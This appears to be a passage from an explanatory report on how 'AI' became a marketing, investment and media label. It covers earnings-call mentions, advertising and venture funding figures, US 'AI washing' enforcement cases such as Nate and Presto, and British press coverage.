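The longest series of numbers comes from earnings calls, on which executives discuss a company's results with investors and analysts. The financial data company FactSet counts the calls whose transcripts contain "AI". *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q2 Earnings Calls* (Butters, 2023) gives the figures around ChatGPT's release for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The term came up on 117 calls about the first quarter of 2023 and 177 about the second, compared with a quarterly average of 60 over the previous five years.

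The count was still rising three years later. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reports that the term came up on a record 337 of 498 calls about the first quarter of 2026, or 68%. Among financial companies, the share was 92%. Investors' interest gives executives a strong reason to mention AI. A single mention is enough for a call to count, and the search can't distinguish a bank's chatbot from its fraud detection, so the figures show how widely companies use the word but not what they mean by it.

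Ad spending rose sharply later. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* (2026) cites estimates that a group of companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity spent $333.6 million on American television ads in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. The group's estimated spending on digital ads more than tripled, to $426 million. Sensor Tower, which covers a different set of companies, put American ad spending by AI brands at $424 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier. OpenAI has also moved heavily into podcast advertising, where its spending surged in the third quarter of 2026, according to Radio Ink's *OpenAI, Auto Brands Power Podcast Spending Gains in Q3* (2026).

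Marketing Brew (2026) breaks down the television spending by company, using estimates from the ad tracker iSpot. The table compares these estimates with the share of American adults who told Pew in February 2026 that they use each company's chatbot.

| Company | TV ads, 2025 | TV ads, January 1 to April 20, 2026 | Adults who use its chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million | 24% (Gemini) |
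| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million | 14% (Meta AI) |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million | 44% (ChatGPT) |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million | 17% (Copilot) |
| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million | 6% (Claude) |

Together, the five companies spent about $399 million in 2025 and $266 million in less than four months of 2026. The 2026 figure includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second ad cost around $8 million, so extrapolating it to a full year would be wrong.

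### Did the word simply follow use?

The main alternative to the marketing explanation is that people came to associate "AI" with chatbots because they had used them and found them useful, or at least striking. On this account, companies used the word the way their customers already did.

ChatGPT's early history supports this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" with a blog post, some social media messages and no known advertising campaign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still announced a million users within five days. ChatGPT already had a large audience when OpenAI ran its first Super Bowl ad in February 2025. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024, 34% about two weeks after the ad, and 44% in February 2026.

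ChatGPT use rose by 11 points in the year before OpenAI's first big year of television advertising and by 10 points during it, so these figures don't show that the ads sped up growth. Growth might have slowed without the ads, though, and the 10-point rise is slightly uncertain because Pew changed its question. Until 2025 it asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and in 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use it.

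The same change affects Pew's figures for chatbots in general, which rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up should say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the true increase may be larger than 16 points. But asking everyone could have inflated the increase by including users who would earlier have said they had never heard of chatbots. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day, and 38% of those with jobs use them for work.

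If advertising were the main reason people think of chatbots, the companies that spent the most on it should have the most users. But Google spent almost three times as much as OpenAI on television advertising in 2025, and Gemini had little more than half as many users as ChatGPT. Putting Copilot on the Windows taskbar didn't close the gap for Microsoft either, since only 17% of adults use it. These comparisons aren't a clean test, because companies that are behind have more reason to advertise, and some of the money may have promoted other AI products. Still, they make it hard to believe that advertising created the demand.

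In early 2026, companies were promoting the word "agent" much faster than the public was adopting the products. Pew's survey began nine days after the Super Bowl, and hardly anyone named agents first. A few respondents may have been thinking of an agent when they said "ChatGPT", which can also carry out tasks. Few named virtual assistants first either, although Google had advertised conversation with a machine since 2016 and had the Google Assistant on 100 million devices by May 2017.

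But use can't be the whole explanation. People used spam filters, maps and recommendations for years before ChatGPT, and more people still use these than use chatbots, but few name them when asked about AI. If the word followed use, they should be near the top of Pew's list. Chatbots differ partly because companies made them visible, by giving them a window and a conversational manner. Companies like Microsoft also told people they were talking to an AI, and so did journalists. The name "ChatGPT" doesn't contain the word "AI", and people could otherwise have gone on calling it a chatbot or just ChatGPT, as they say "Google" for a search engine.

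Companies can also directly increase how much people use AI. Many Americans read AI summaries in search results without asking for them, because search companies put them there. This counts as evidence that use explains what people take "AI" to mean, even though the use results from a vendor's decision.

The most direct test would compare people who have seen the same marketing but differ in whether they use chatbots. Pew asked the same people what first comes to mind when they think of AI and whether they use a chatbot. If users name chatbots far more often than non-users of the same age and education, that would suggest the association comes from experience. If the two groups name them about equally often, it must come from advertising, news or other people. The overall figures don't settle this, because the people who think of chatbots first could all be users, or many could be non-users.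 It would also help to repeat the question in countries where people use chatbots as much as Americans do but see fewer ads for them.

On present evidence, chatbots became the leading example of AI more because people use them than because of companies' choices, though those choices better explain why people call chatbots "AI" at all.

### Signs of retreat

A few vendors have begun to doubt that the label helps sell products. At a press briefing for the CES technology show in January 2026, Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, said that AI wasn't why consumers bought computers and that the term probably confused them more than it helped. The computers Dell was announcing still had the extra processor that makes a machine an "AI PC", but the company had stopped leading its marketing with the term. Researchers did much the same in the 1990s, when they continued AI work under other names.

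Dell looks like an exception so far. Its remarks concerned consumer hardware, where most buyers already get their AI over the internet and have little reason to pay for a special processor. Elsewhere, companies used the word more than ever in the following months, on earnings calls as well as in advertising. The poor reception of some ads hasn't stopped them. Viewers reacted "sharply" negatively to the AI commercials in the 2026 Super Bowl, according to Marketing Brew, and Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research company Gartner, called that year's spending a "full-on ad blitz to build trust".

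## How did investment reward the label?

Investors gave companies another reason, besides customer demand, to use the word "AI". Start-ups classed as AI have raised larger sums than other software companies since about 2015, and in early 2026 they took most of the world's venture capital. These figures are weak evidence of the label's value, because most of the recent money went to a few companies that could probably have raised it under any name. The best evidence that a fashionable word can attract investment by itself comes from the dot-com boom.

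### Why the label is worth having

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young private companies, expecting a few big successes to pay for many failures. Suppose one of these companies sells software that reads invoices. Its founders know whether the software learned from thousands of examples, follows rules that a programmer wrote, or quietly passes the hard invoices to people. An investor sees a demonstration, a website and some slides, which could look much the same in all three cases. Finding out would mean paying an expert to examine the code, which isn't worth doing for every company an investor considers and rejects.

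Investors sort companies by category first, so a start-up without the AI tag won't come up when they search a database for AI companies. Having the tag gets a start-up more meetings, which can lead to competing offers and a higher price. This can happen even if nobody believes the label is always accurate.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something about applicants' ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. The AI label doesn't meet that condition, because adding "AI" to a website is equally easy whatever the software does. The label should therefore stop being informative, and investors should learn to ignore it. They evidently hadn't by 2019, and the main study from that year suggests a reason.

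### The 2,830 "AI start-ups"

The London venture capital firm MMC Ventures individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries for *The State of AI 2019*, published in March 2019. It found evidence that AI was material to what 1,580 of them offered.

The firm rounded this to 60%, which led to the much-repeated claim that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups don't use AI. The unrounded shares are 56% and 44%, but the larger problem is that the claim treats a lack of evidence as proof. David Kelnar, who led the research, said his team had looked at websites and product documents and found no mention of AI in the remaining cases. A company can use machine learning without advertising it. Barclays, which worked with the firm, kept some of this caution in its press release *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019), which referred to companies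 that showed "little evidence of AI". The business school HEC Paris went further and wrote that the companies did not use AI in a significant way.

Many people also took the number as a count of companies that had lied. TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype* begins by describing start-ups that "classify themselves" as AI companies, then corrects this a few paragraphs later. Third-party websites, including Crunchbase and CB Insights, had classified them, and many of the start-ups had never claimed to be AI companies. Kelnar thought most of them probably knew about the label. They had little incentive to correct it, as HEC Paris points out. A company can profit from a label that someone else gives it.

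The same study helps explain why investors kept using such an unreliable label. AI was central to the business of only about 8% of new European start-ups, compared with 56% of companies tagged as AI. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since the tagged companies were of all ages. Still, the difference is large enough to make the tag a useful first filter, even for an investor who knows it is often wrong, and mistagged companies benefit from that.

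### What explains the extra money?

Start-ups with the AI label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology companies, according to TechHQ's account of the research. MMC Ventures gives reasons for the gap other than the label. AI start-ups needed more money because specialists were expensive, a first usable product took longer to build, and complicated installations required bigger teams. Companies developing general-purpose AI technology had the highest costs, and they made up a tenth of the AI start-ups but took a fifth of the capital.

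Fashion also contributed to the high prices. Worldwide venture investment in young AI companies had risen fifteenfold in five years, and many investors were competing for relatively few companies. The firm advised investors to consider whether they were willing to "overpay". It had put half of its recent investment into AI companies, so it had some interest in justifying the high prices, but its explanations are sensible. Overpaying for a real AI company is also different from paying for the label.

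To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to compare the 1,250 companies for which the study found no evidence of AI with similar companies that didn't have the label. If the labeled companies raised more, the label would be the likely explanation. Even then, founders who are good at publicity might be better both at getting the label and at raising money. The best test would follow companies whose label changed while their product stayed the same.

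MMC Ventures also predicted that the gap in funding would shrink as AI companies became more common. Later figures allow a rough check.

### Venture funding since 2022

CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) covers venture deals worldwide. The table shows the totals of its quarterly figures and AI's share of the money and deals. The last two columns give the median deal size, meaning half of all deals were smaller.

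| | Money raised by AI companies | Share of all money | Share of all deals | Median AI deal | Median of all deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $81.1 billion | 16% | 12% | $3.7 million | $2.6 million |
| 2023 | $67.3 billion | 21% | 15% | $2.8 million | $2.1 million |
| 2024 | $124.3 billion | 36% | 20% | $3.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 2025 | $217.4 billion | 46% | 24% | $4.0 million | $3.1 million |
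| January–March 2026 | $226.2 billion | 79% | 30% | $4.9 million | $4.0 million |

AI companies raised more in the first three months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. But three LLM developers, OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion) and xAI ($7.5 billion), received 71% of that quarter's AI funding and 56% of all venture funding worldwide. In the United States alone, five companies raised $195.6 billion that quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) puts the US total at $267.2 billion.

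These giant rounds are poor evidence for the value of the label. Investors in a round as large as OpenAI's $122 billion can examine the company's accounts and technology and talk to its customers, so they don't need to rely on how a database classifies it. If the label matters, it should matter most for small, young companies with little revenue to inspect, so the number and size of ordinary deals are more informative than the totals.

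In 2022, the median AI deal was 42% larger than the median for all deals. By early 2026, it was just over 20% larger. MMC Ventures predicted this narrowing, and Spence's argument would lead one to expect it as more companies use the label. Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because "all deals" includes AI deals, which make up a growing share. Comparing deals at the same stage would probably also show a larger gap, since 73% of AI deals in early 2026 were at an early stage, when companies raise less, compared with 64% of all deals. *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026), by the American law firm Fenwick, found that AI companies still raised more than the market median in their first funding rounds, and at higher valuations.

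### How much of it is "AI" depends on who counts

Estimates of AI's share of the world's venture funding vary widely. For 2025, CB Insights puts it at 46%, the management consultancy Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) at just over a quarter, and the data company PitchBook at more than half, as SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports. The gap is proportionally wider for 2023, for which Bain counted 7% and CB Insights three times that. For the first quarter of 2026, Fenwick gives 61% and CB Insights 79%.

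Some of this comes from disagreement about what counts as venture capital. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reports that companies raised $330.9 billion worldwide that quarter, $45 billion more than CB Insights reports. Headline sums can also mislead by including money committed earlier. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report on American deals from PitchBook and an industry association, point out that investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter.

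But differing ideas of what counts as an AI company probably matter more. Stanford and colleagues calculate that AI took 86% of American venture funding in the first half of 2026. Their report also lists 15 of the most valuable private companies, and PitchBook tags 13 of them "AI & machine learning". Those 13 include Stripe, which processes payments, the betting market Polymarket, and Rippling, which sells software for personnel departments. The other two are a cryptocurrency company and a health insurer. All of these businesses may well use machine learning, for example to detect fraud, but by that standard almost any large software company would be an AI company.

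An 86% share therefore doesn't mean that 86% of the money went into developing AI, and the figure comes from an extraordinary half-year. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts AI's share of American funding over the first nine months at 82.7%. If both figures come from the same data, AI's share in the third quarter alone was a little over two-thirds. Worldwide funding across all sectors had fallen to about half its first-quarter level by then, according to the KPMG total in *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (Financial News, 2026), though a few AI deals still dominated. AI's share has risen steeply since 2023 by every count, but its level depends on the definition used.

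What the tags mean has also changed since the 2019 study. A start-up no longer has to train its own model, because it can send customers' requests to an LLM that another company runs. Stanford and colleagues describe these models as a base layer for founders to build on. A company can add an AI feature this way in an afternoon and truthfully claim to use AI. The label is probably more accurate but less informative to investors than it was in 2019.

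### Could the money have narrowed the word?

Concentrated funding could push the meaning of "AI" towards chatbots. When OpenAI or Anthropic raises a record sum, journalists report it as AI news, and readers learn to connect the word with those companies. The money also lets the companies advertise their chatbots and offer them for free. Founders who see where investment is going may rebuild their products around an LLM, or at least describe them as LLM products.

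Investors, however, seem to be using the word more broadly. Excluding the money that went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, AI companies still took 53% of venture funding in early 2026. Six of the ten largest AI deals in that quarter went to companies that make robots or driverless vehicles, or software to control them, including the robot-taxi company Waymo and a builder of unmanned ships. Fortune (2025) quotes a view of AI as "not a singular technology" but something that "is becoming part of everything". MMC Ventures had already predicted in 2019 that the distinction between AI companies and other software companies would eventually disappear.

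The public doesn't seem to take its idea of AI from where the money goes, either. Waymo raised $16 billion on February 2, 2026, the third-largest venture deal of the quarter. About two weeks later, Pew began a survey asking people what they first associate with AI, and hardly anyone named driverless cars. One deal is a weak test, since most people pay no attention to venture capital. But their inattention is also a reason to doubt that funding changes what they mean by "AI", except through the products it pays for.

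### Names and share prices

Share prices are a better test of a name's value than start-up funding. A start-up raises money perhaps once a year, in private, while a listed company's share price changes throughout the trading day. When a company announces a new name, researchers can compare how its shares move with the rest of the market.

The classic study, *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001), examined 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether a company did most of its business online or hardly any, and the researchers found no sign that it faded soon afterwards. In 2005, Cooper and other colleagues found that after the boom ended, companies could also raise their share price by dropping ".com" from their names.

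Spence's model doesn't explain these results very well. Listed companies publish audited accounts, so investors could have looked up how much business a company did online. They responded to the name anyway, either because they hadn't checked or because they expected others to buy. If that can happen even with companies whose accounts are public, it could also happen with start-ups.

Comparable evidence for AI is harder to interpret. The software company C3 Energy renamed itself C3 IoT in 2016, when the internet of things was in fashion, and C3.ai in 2019. It didn't go public until late 2020, so it had no public share price at the time of either change. In January 2023, shares in the online publisher BuzzFeed more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's technology to help make quizzes. By late April they had lost the entire gain. The jump looks like a reaction to the word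 "AI", but investors may also have been responding to the product change itself, or to a newspaper's recent report that BuzzFeed had a lucrative deal with Meta.

The same problem affects attempts to link share prices to mentions of AI in company filings or on earnings calls. Executives seldom mention AI without also describing a new product, a purchase or a contract, and the price may be reacting to that. Companies that already benefit from AI also have the most to say about it. US authorities have prosecuted executives for deceiving investors about AI, which suggests that some people expected to profit from such claims, but doesn't show how much the claims were worth. A study like the dot-com one would need companies that added "AI" to their names and changed nothing else.

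### Did the money follow the technology?

The obvious alternative explanation is that investors put money into AI because it was getting much better. On this view, the label didn't matter. Investors wanted companies that could build or use the new models, which everyone happened to call "AI".

The timing mostly supports the view that investors weren't simply chasing the word "AI". AI companies raised less in 2023 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had made the word inescapable. In the last quarter of 2023, they raised $13.6 billion worldwide, the same amount as in the quarter when ChatGPT was released a year earlier. The number of AI deals was also almost unchanged from one year to the next. In the last quarter of 2024, AI funding jumped from $20.6 billion to $56.1 billion.

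By then investors had seen two years of rapid growth in chatbot use, and OpenAI had just released its first reasoning model. The release can't account for much of the jump, since large deals often take months to negotiate. But investors do seem to have waited for more than the AI label. They also had other reasons for caution in 2023, when overall start-up funding fell by more than a third. AI's share rose that year only because funding for other start-ups fell faster.

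Customers' spending also suggests that the products work, since businesses don't keep paying for a label for long if the product doesn't. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, publishes an index of what businesses buy. According to figures Dominguez cites, 44% of the businesses in the index were paying Anthropic and 41% were paying OpenAI by September 2026.

Progress also depended on investment, because training better models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so we can't say that capabilities came first and investment simply followed. Real progress doesn't justify every valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion before its February 2026 funding round and at $900 billion before the next one, three months later. Stanford and colleagues warn that such valuations can intensify the rush to invest, and that relying so heavily on one theme raises the risk of a broad fall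 if AI companies disappoint. Investors in railways and the internet lost fortunes on companies that had little to offer beyond being in the right industry, even though both technologies worked.

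## When is a claim to use AI false, and who polices it?

In the United States, a company can get into legal trouble for making a specific false or unsupported claim about its AI, if the claim matters to the people buying its products or shares. Regulators call this "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating how good a product is for the environment. Two federal agencies bring most of the public cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and small businesses. Neither can bring criminal charges, so the Justice Department does in the worst cases.

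The claims fall into four types. Some companies secretly used people to do work they sold as automated. Others didn't have the AI they described, passed off a supplier's technology as their own, or advertised results they had never shown. Most of the companies settled without admitting or denying anything, so courts have tested very few of the facts.

### The people behind Nate's "AI"

Albert Saniger founded the New York start-up Nate in 2018 to speed up online shopping. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the example of a shopper who finds a pair of sneakers on a shop's website, opens Nate's app and taps "buy". Nate's AI would then supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase.

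Saniger raised over $42 million for the company. In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him separately. He has pleaded not guilty. The table compares what he told investors with what the government alleges, mostly based on the SEC's civil complaint (SEC, 2025).

| When | What Saniger told investors | What the government alleges |
|---|---|---|
| First funding round, 2019–20 | The app could "transact online without human intervention" | Contractors had to process every order by hand |
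| Same round | An order took 10 seconds on average | Manual orders took much longer |
| February 2020 | Automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time | People completed virtually all orders |
| Second round, 2021 | Nate's neural networks could read web pages and shop as consumers do | The automation rate in June was "essentially zero" |
| After June 2022 | People completed purchases only in certain "edge cases" | Workers and simple bots completed the orders |

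Most of the workers were in the Philippines, where Nate used hundreds of call-centre contractors. Saniger had bought some AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the technology could never complete purchases consistently.

One fund's employee bought something through the app before the fund invested, and the purchase went through. The employee also asked how often a person had to step in, and received the 93% to 97% figure. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. The SEC alleges that Saniger made engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. It also alleges that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' e-mail addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later.

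In autumn 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had his engineers build bots, programs that could complete purchases on particular websites. He had earlier dismissed competitors' products as "dumb bots" and warned investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product. In June 2022 the technology news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Nate couldn't complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Investors lost tens of millions of dollars, though Saniger had already sold $3 million of his shares.

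To prove its main fraud charge, the SEC must show that Saniger made a false or misleading statement about a material fact, and that he knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC argues that investors would have judged from the claims about neural networks how advanced the technology was and how easily it could grow. A company that pays someone to type in each order has to hire more people as sales rise, whereas software can handle extra orders at little cost.

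The evidence about what Saniger knew comes largely from inside the company. The SEC alleges that the heads of engineering told him they hadn't developed working AI, and that an employee confirmed the "essentially zero" rate to him in a message on June 11, 2021. Prosecutors add that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate, telling staff it was a trade secret. This would be hard to explain if he believed the system worked.

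The defence might point out that his February 2020 e-mail gave the success rate for "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base representative of the whole world. But he was answering a question about how often people needed to get involved, and he implied that they seldom did. The SEC has also brought a charge, part of which requires proof only of negligence. In the criminal case, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and each of the two counts carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

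Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026, according to *The First Real Test*, a briefing by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for November 5, 2026. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve him with papers in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls the Saniger matter the first over AI claims to investors to head for trial, so it could be the first to show how such charges hold up against a determined defence.

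The Nate case may reveal less about AI than about fraud in general. The D&O Diary's *Tech Exec Charged with AI Washing-Related Securities Fraud* (2025) describes the alleged scheme as "garden-variety fraud" that would have attracted prosecutors whatever the technology. Quinn Emanuel compares it with Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million for its own analyser while running most samples on modified machines from other manufacturers. The D&O Diary also points out that Nate was a private company. Securities law covers start-ups raising money from venture capital firms, though founders sometimes assume it applies only to companies listed on a stock exchange.

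### AI that was missing, borrowed or unproven

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert AI-driven forecasts. The SEC (2024) found these claims false and fined Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

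It isn't clear that either firm lacked AI. *SEC's AI washing charges 'a marketing stunt'* (Brownell, 2024) quotes messages that Delphia's chief executive, Andrew Peek, sent customers a few days after the announcement. Peek said that Delphia had used machine learning to forecast the finances of hundreds of companies, but that some of its marketing had mistakenly suggested it used client data. He added that he wasn't denying the allegations, as the settlement required. His account is self-interested, but it fits the part of the SEC's order quoted in Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters*, which found that Delphia had collected some client data but never used it in its algorithms. On that reading, Delphia did use AI, but without the client data its marketing described.

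Global Predictions seems to have had a chatbot that could pass on investment advice, but Financial Planning reports that conventional algorithms generated the advice. A customer might easily have assumed that the chatbot was choosing the investments.

In May 2026, the FTC alleged that CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms had promoted an AI tool that did not exist at all. The companies had told business customers that the tool, called "Active Listening", could pick up relevant conversations through smart devices, so that advertisers could reach the people speaking. According to the FTC's allegations, summarised in DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the companies collected no voice data. They bought e-mail lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total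 under proposed settlements.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a working AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, but at first the AI belonged to another company. The SEC found (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025) that every unit in commercial use between November 2021 and September 2022 ran on speech technology owned and operated by a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in documents for investors. It mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto in a press release, but the SEC found that investors couldn't tell from this how much Presto relied on its supplier.

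Presto then introduced its own version and claimed that it eliminated human order taking. Its software turned a customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the customer. Workers entered every order in the original version, and still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

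Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, counting orders that restaurant staff hadn't touched even if people elsewhere had worked on them. One executive had warned colleagues that investors were hearing about high accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The SEC charged Presto under a provision that doesn't require intent to deceive. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*).

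Performance claims can be unlawful even if a product does use AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or a chatbot had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in independent testing on general-purpose text, the tool was right only 53% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if half the texts came from people. Workado had said it developed the tool with material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

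Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. The company may not advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence for the figure. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC each year for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The same month, the FTC alleged that another company, Air AI, had misled customers about its AI tool, including how much money they could make with it.

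Kubient, an advertising company, told investors when it went public that its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and received a year and a day in prison. Prosecutors described that case as accounting fraud, so the sentence wasn't simply a punishment for exaggerating what AI could do.

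### How much enforcement is there?

DLA Piper counts the FTC's action against CMG as the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026) writes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the FTC started more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless the firms behind them define AI washing differently, and DLA Piper's is more precise. Both firms advise companies on such legal risks, so they have some reason to make enforcement sound intense. Thirteen cases in over two years is not many, given how many products are labeled AI.

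Investors also sue companies directly. Quinn Emanuel cites figures showing that shareholders filed seven class actions over AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. These are accusations too, and many shareholder lawsuits follow a fall in the share price, so the increase doesn't show that companies were lying more often.

Some cases against AI companies are not about AI washing. In August 2026 the SEC filed settled charges against the start-up GenesisAI and its founder. *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes alleged falsehoods about projected revenue, valuation and customer demand. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged officers of a company selling AI for business automation, mainly over statements about its finances. Counting such cases as AI washing would make false claims about AI look more common than the evidence shows.

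Enforcement has continued from President Biden's administration into President Trump's. Under Biden, the SEC brought its first cases and the FTC announced a group of actions called "Operation AI Comply" in September 2024. The D&O Diary warned against reading the Nate charges as a sign of Trump's policy, since the investigation must have begun well before he took office. The FTC's later cases are better evidence of that policy. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that it was encouraging growth in the AI market by pursuing those who undermine innovation through deception.

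The same concern for innovation helps explain why the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, in December 2025. In 2024, the FTC had accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive others, because the tool could write fake customer reviews, and Rytr settled. The following year, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation.

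When the FTC reopened the Rytr case, it criticised the earlier charge as too broad, according to DLA Piper. It gave a narrower example of when a supplier is responsible for someone else's deception: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers use to mislead their customers. Five months later, the FTC accused CMG's two smaller partners of doing this. The Rytr case had been about what customers could do with an AI tool, not about a false claim that the tool used AI. Setting the order aside therefore gave makers of AI tools more protection but did little to limit action against AI washing.

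Companies can also face criticism without a government case. The National Advertising Division, part of an American industry body, reviews advertisements for accuracy. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but they are public, and lawyers and regulators can refer to them. Fleischaker lists problems the Division has found with AI advertising, including features advertised as available before their release and demonstrations that made products look more reliable than they were. The Division has also objected to productivity claims based on how productive users felt.

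These enforcement actions are American, but they often involve companies and customers from other countries. Delphia was a Canadian company, but its investment business took no Canadian clients, so the US regulator acted. When Brownell asked Canada's securities regulators in April 2024 whether they were preparing their own cases, a spokesperson said they were monitoring AI washing. European regulators can also act without a special law, because EU consumer law already forbids misleading claims about a product's main characteristics.

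### What companies can legally say

American courts distinguish false statements of fact from "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. A company that calls its software "revolutionary" or promises "a smarter way to work" hasn't said anything a court could easily check. If it says "Our software completes 95% of orders without human help", investigators can compare that claim with the company's records. Statements in between are harder to classify, since a vague phrase can be misleading if a demonstration or sales pitch gives it a specific meaning.

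Describing a plan also carries less risk than claiming a present ability. Fleischaker contrasts saying "we are working on" a feature with saying "our AI-powered platform can" do something. Saniger could have told investors that Nate hoped to automate purchases and was using contractors in the meantime. Many start-ups begin by doing work by hand, and investors might still have funded Nate, though probably at a lower price.

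The word "AI" alone is a poor basis for a case, because official definitions are broad. A business that calls its fraud-detection software AI may be technically right, even if the software hasn't changed in ten years and the business added the label to impress investors. Microsoft's announcement that listed layers among Paint's AI enhancements would also be hard to challenge, because regulators would have to show that readers understood layers to be AI and that this affected a decision.

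A company that never claims to use AI is safer still, even if a database wrongly lists it as an AI company. Silence is generally fraud only if it makes something else the company said misleading, as Presto's silence about its supplier did.

Claims about how well an AI product performs are easier to police. However, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that regulators are still developing standards for what counts as reliable evidence of performance. A detector of AI-written text might be 98% accurate on student essays but fail on blog posts, so a company could quote a real test result and still mislead most of its customers.

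The case against Nate shows how much can depend on a company's exact words. The SEC describes Nate's bots as much less advanced than the AI Saniger had promised, because they worked only on websites they had been "specifically trained on". Some definitions of AI might well include such software. If Nate had used bots from the beginning and advertised only "AI-powered checkout", the SEC would have had a much weaker case. But Saniger had told investors that Nate didn't use bots and that people rarely had to step in, and the SEC can check both claims without deciding what "AI" means.

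## Does news coverage repeat the industry's account?

It often does, but less uniformly than some critics of the press suggest. Journalists build many AI stories around companies' products and announcements, and they quote people from business more than any other outside group. But since ChatGPT's release, they have written far more about fraud, cheating and other dangers. Coverage of "AI" also ranges well beyond LLMs.

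The evidence comes from content analysis. Researchers collect articles, write rules for sorting them (for example, by tone or by who is speaking), and have people or software apply the rules. When people do the sorting, several usually read some of the same articles to check that they agree.

### British coverage in 2018

The best-known study, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), predates ChatGPT by four years. It analysed eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

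A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The press release gives this figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says it was a third of the unique sources. Industry sources were the largest group but not a majority, so industry led the coverage more through the choice of subjects than through the choice of sources.

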